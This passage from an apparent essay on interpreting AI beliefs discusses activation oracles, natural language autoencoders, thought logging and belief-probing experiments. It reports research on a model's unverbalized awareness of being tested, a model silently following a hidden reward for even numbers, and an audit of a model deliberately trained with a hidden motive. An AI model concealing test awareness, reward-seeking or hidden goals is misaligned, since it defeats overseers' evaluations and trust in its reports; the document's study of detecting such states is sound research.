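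They also found that some oracles answer "no" to nearly everything. On one task, an oracle was right only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But when a case where the right answer was "yes" was compared with one where it was "no", the oracle had given "yes" a higher probability in the first case 83 percent of the time, so its internal calculations held information that its answers didn't. Asking the same question several times also helps. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94 percent were right, but this left only about a fifth of the cases.

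*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its authors could not reproduce the *LatentQA* decoder from the released code, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists doubts about how well such decoders generalize.

The training questions are mostly about a model's tone, its instructions or the text it has read, and few are about what it believes. Somebody who asks an oracle "Does the model believe that profits are up?" will get a fluent answer about belief, but the person asking introduced that term.

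### Descriptions without a question

The newest tools can describe an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two networks trained together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor is trained to recover the activation from the English alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The researchers measure success by the fraction of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

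The researchers used these descriptions to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed someone was testing it but didn't say so. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness in 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark and 16 percent of runs in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The figures also changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or altered activations linked to being tested.

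Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check any of this against what the model really believes, which they call unobservable. Some of the descriptions they counted also fall short of attributing a belief. One of them, "Consistent with swebench task format", is only a remark about the text. A person can notice that a puzzle looks like an exam question without thinking that she is taking an exam. In such cases, it is the researchers who infer "believes it is being tested" from "resembles a test". Another description comes much closer to attributing a belief: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

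Another experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers changed what the model seemed to believe. The model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's description at one point in the instructions and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. An agent that wanted a high score would do this if it had changed its mind about how to get one, but so would an agent that the edit had made dislike even numbers. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the edit changed a belief or a desire.

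The descriptions also contain many invented claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that wasn't in the text. Claims were more often right when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighboring tokens rather than appearing once. Different tools can also describe the same activation differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an autoencoder's description with an oracle's answer and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts. Both might have been right about different things, as Jones and Brown could be.

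### Thought logging

In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers proposes a more ambitious tool called a thought logger. It would use the computational facts about an AI system, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to keep a running record of the system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then the judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

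The idea has a precedent in a problem David Lewis posed in 1974, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physics, as Nozick's Martians do, but she also wants to know what Karl believes. Lewis thought nobody could do this in real life. Chalmers thinks AI systems make the task much more practical, because engineers have nearly all the relevant facts about them.

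A log has to record attitudes as well as concepts. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system doesn't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". And a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants to start a war. Most current methods can't reliably make these distinctions. Each probe looks for one proposition, and researchers need to know when that proposition is true to train the probe. Probes also work better for beliefs than for goals. Features, like the ones for Texas, mostly stand for concepts. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it can leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

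Even a perfect method couldn't list every attitude a system has. Anyone who believes that profits are up arguably also believes that profits are up or the moon is made of cheese, and so on forever, so a log would have to be limited to active or important attitudes. Some thoughts might have no English translation, and Chalmers suggests that logs may need new notation for them. What a system's thoughts are about may also depend on its surroundings, such as whether a trading agent is connected to a real or simulated exchange. There is no complete theory of how to get from computational facts to beliefs, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

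The natural language autoencoder meets one of his requirements, since nobody has to decide in advance which thoughts to look for. But it doesn't produce anything close to a log. It writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens each, a full account of a 500-token answer would take 150,000 tokens. Much of that text would be repetitive or wrong, and somebody would still have to extract the beliefs from it.

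Chalmers also considers the objection that an engineer could predict an AI system from its algorithm, without such a log. He agrees that the algorithm will often give better predictions, but he defends belief talk because people can follow it and because it supplies reasons and generalizations that the algorithm leaves out. However, a thought logger would attribute beliefs because Chalmers's specification requires it to, so even a very successful one would not show whether an interpreter without that requirement would do the same.

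### Centaur, a predictor that doesn't mention beliefs

Other artificial interpreters predict behavior without attributing mental states. The best-known example is Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They took the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened in the experiment up to then. It did better than psychologists' specialized models in almost every experiment when tested on people whose data the researchers had held back. It also still predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, such as by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

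Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the earlier choices than on what the instructions meant.

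Even if Centaur predicts people well without mentioning beliefs, that doesn't show that a superior predictor could do without them. Centaur outputs only a choice, so it couldn't have mentioned beliefs. It was also built from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text about what people think and want, and it may use some of that internally. Similarly, an oracle that does talk about beliefs may not use them internally.

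### Inherited belief talk

Suppose someone trained a language model only on mid-eighteenth-century chemistry books. It would say that a candle goes out in a sealed jar because the air has become full of phlogiston. It would be right that the candle goes out, and could make many other correct predictions in the same terms, but nobody would conclude that it had discovered phlogiston.

The tools that describe activations also get their talk of beliefs from human writing. Other language models wrote much of the tools' further training data, and people ask the tools about beliefs or read beliefs into what they write. A report that the trading agent believes profits are up may still be accurate, but it doesn't show that the interpreter developed the concept of belief independently.

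The natural language autoencoder doesn't avoid the problem, even though it is rewarded for reconstructing activations and not for writing like a human. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, and the finished descriptions kept the style of those summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving, so good reconstruction doesn't require English, let alone talk of beliefs.

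The English descriptions carry information. When the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French, the reconstructions were only slightly worse, so the reconstructor must have relied mainly on what the words meant. That is a reason to take the descriptions seriously as descriptions. We can't tell from this whether another vocabulary would have worked better, because the training never compared vocabularies.

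An interpreter's own training can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Without access to the model's training data, auditors succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when they had the autoencoder, and in less than 3 percent when they had other tools. But the autoencoder's verbalizer had started as a copy of the model being audited, so its weights already reflected the documents that described the motive. It could have drawn on its own memory as well as on the activations it was reading. This may help an auditor, but it's a drawback for anyone who wants to know what an independent observer would find.

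### A cleaner test

A better experiment would train a predictor on the behavior of AI agents, without any human language, and then look inside it for something that plays the role of belief. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) suggested a related project, studying which mind-reading skills emerge when agents learn by trial and error. ToMnet is the closest existing work to the proposed experiment, but Rabinowitz and colleagues examined its internal summaries mainly for information about the agents' characters and favorite objects. They tested how it handled agents' false beliefs through its predictions, or after training it on reports of belief.

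Suppose that agents move around a building with opaque and glass walls, and that objects sometimes move while no agent is looking. The predictor receives data on everything in the building and is trained only to predict what each agent will do next, without reports of the agents' beliefs or labels for their goals. After training, researchers look for a variable in its activations that tracks where each agent last saw an object, even if the object has since moved.

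The glass and walls are there to rule out distance as an explanation. An agent can see a distant object through glass but not a nearby one behind a wall. A predictor that had learned only that distant changes matter less would get both cases wrong. Researchers could also compare situations that are identical now but have different pasts. The agent and the object are in the same places in both versions, but the agent watched the object move in only one.

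Scoring the false beliefs separately would be important. If an object has moved without the agent seeing it in 10 percent of cases, a probe that reads the object's true location will score 90 percent overall, despite being wrong every time the agent is mistaken. A probe for what the agent has seen should do well in those cases too, including with agents and objects it wasn't trained on.

Researchers would then have to show that the predictor uses the variable. If they changed it from "the object is in the east room" to "the object is in the west room", the predictor should now predict that an agent seeking the object will go west and that an agent avoiding it will go east. A variable that combined with different goals in this way, rather than just making "west" more likely for every agent, would play much of the role that a belief plays in the intentional strategy.

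Researchers could also use the experiment to address Nozick's question by repeating it with predictors of different sizes and with different amounts of data. If the variable were clear in small predictors but faded in large ones that predicted better, that would favor the observer-relative answer. If the large predictors relied on another compact variable that worked for many agents but had no simple translation into what those agents had seen or wanted, that would favor the replacement answer. If the original variable persisted as predictions improved, Dennett could reasonably claim that it marks a pattern that good predictors find whatever their limits.

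Even this last result would need careful interpretation, because a very large predictor might contain a working copy of each agent. If an agent remembers where it saw an object, its copy would also store that location. Researchers would find their variable, but it would be part of the simulated agent rather than part of a theory about the agent. To check for this, they could test whether the predictor uses the same variable for agents whose networks store the location in very different ways. A predictor with something like a concept of belief could do so, whereas a simulator would need a separate copy for each kind of agent.

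The test can't remove every human influence, because people would design the building, choose agents whose memories can go out of date, and decide what to look for in the predictor. They might overlook a useful variable that resembles nothing in human psychology, as they nearly overlooked the wall-followers. Failing to find beliefs would therefore be weaker evidence than finding them, unless the researchers could also identify what the predictor was using instead.
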